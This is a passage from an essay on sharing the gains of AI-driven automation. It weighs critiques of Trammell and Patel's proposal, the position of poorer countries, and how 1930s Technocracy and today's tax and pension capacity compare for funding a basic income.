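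Critics have attacked the essay's assumptions more than its arithmetic. They doubt that people would still own the machines, or that anybody would enforce their property rights, if AI systems did everything better than people, including investing and fighting. Trammell and Patel mention the danger that a ruling elite could use a robotic army to suppress revolts, but most of their analysis assumes human ownership. The objection is sound, and it strengthens their case for acting early, because a tax that depends on a working democracy is of little use once people have lost that democracy.

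Critics also ask why inequality would matter if a small tax on an enormous economy could give everyone a safe home, excellent healthcare and $1 million a year to spend. The richest people could spend their billions lobbying against that tax, so extreme inequality would endanger the payments it funds even if nobody minded inequality for its own sake.

People in poorer countries have the least protection. They have been catching up partly because foreign capital made their plentiful labour more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect that catch-up to slow or stop under full automation. The American funds and accounts would pay them nothing, and they cannot vote in American elections. They are in much the same position as the casual dockworkers, who lost their work and had no claim on the fund.

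### How far does the comparison with the 1930s go?

Technocracy's failures are a poor guide to some of what may happen with AI. Scott publicized thousandfold gains in productivity that mostly hadn't happened. AI models already do paid office work and have produced new mathematical proofs, so a forecast of widespread automation deserves more attention now than it did in 1932. The forecast could still be wrong about the date, and cheap software would not by itself make housing plentiful.

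Governments can also do far more than they could then. The US federal government collected roughly 3 per cent of GDP in taxes in 1932 and collects about 17 per cent today. It had no national pension system when Scott became famous. It now pays pensions to tens of millions of people every month, and it sent cheques to most households during the pandemic. A basic income would need much more money, but the government already has ways to deliver it.

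These differences make sharing the gains easier, but another makes it harder. The plans that worked did so in economies that still needed workers. Even Alaska's oil companies needed crews to get the oil out. If AI replaces nearly all human work, the technocrats' worry that wages would no longer buy what machines produced could come true. A government could then give people money to spend, but they would have to protect that income without being able to strike. No group of workers in the 1930s or 1960s, including the dockworkers, had to do that.
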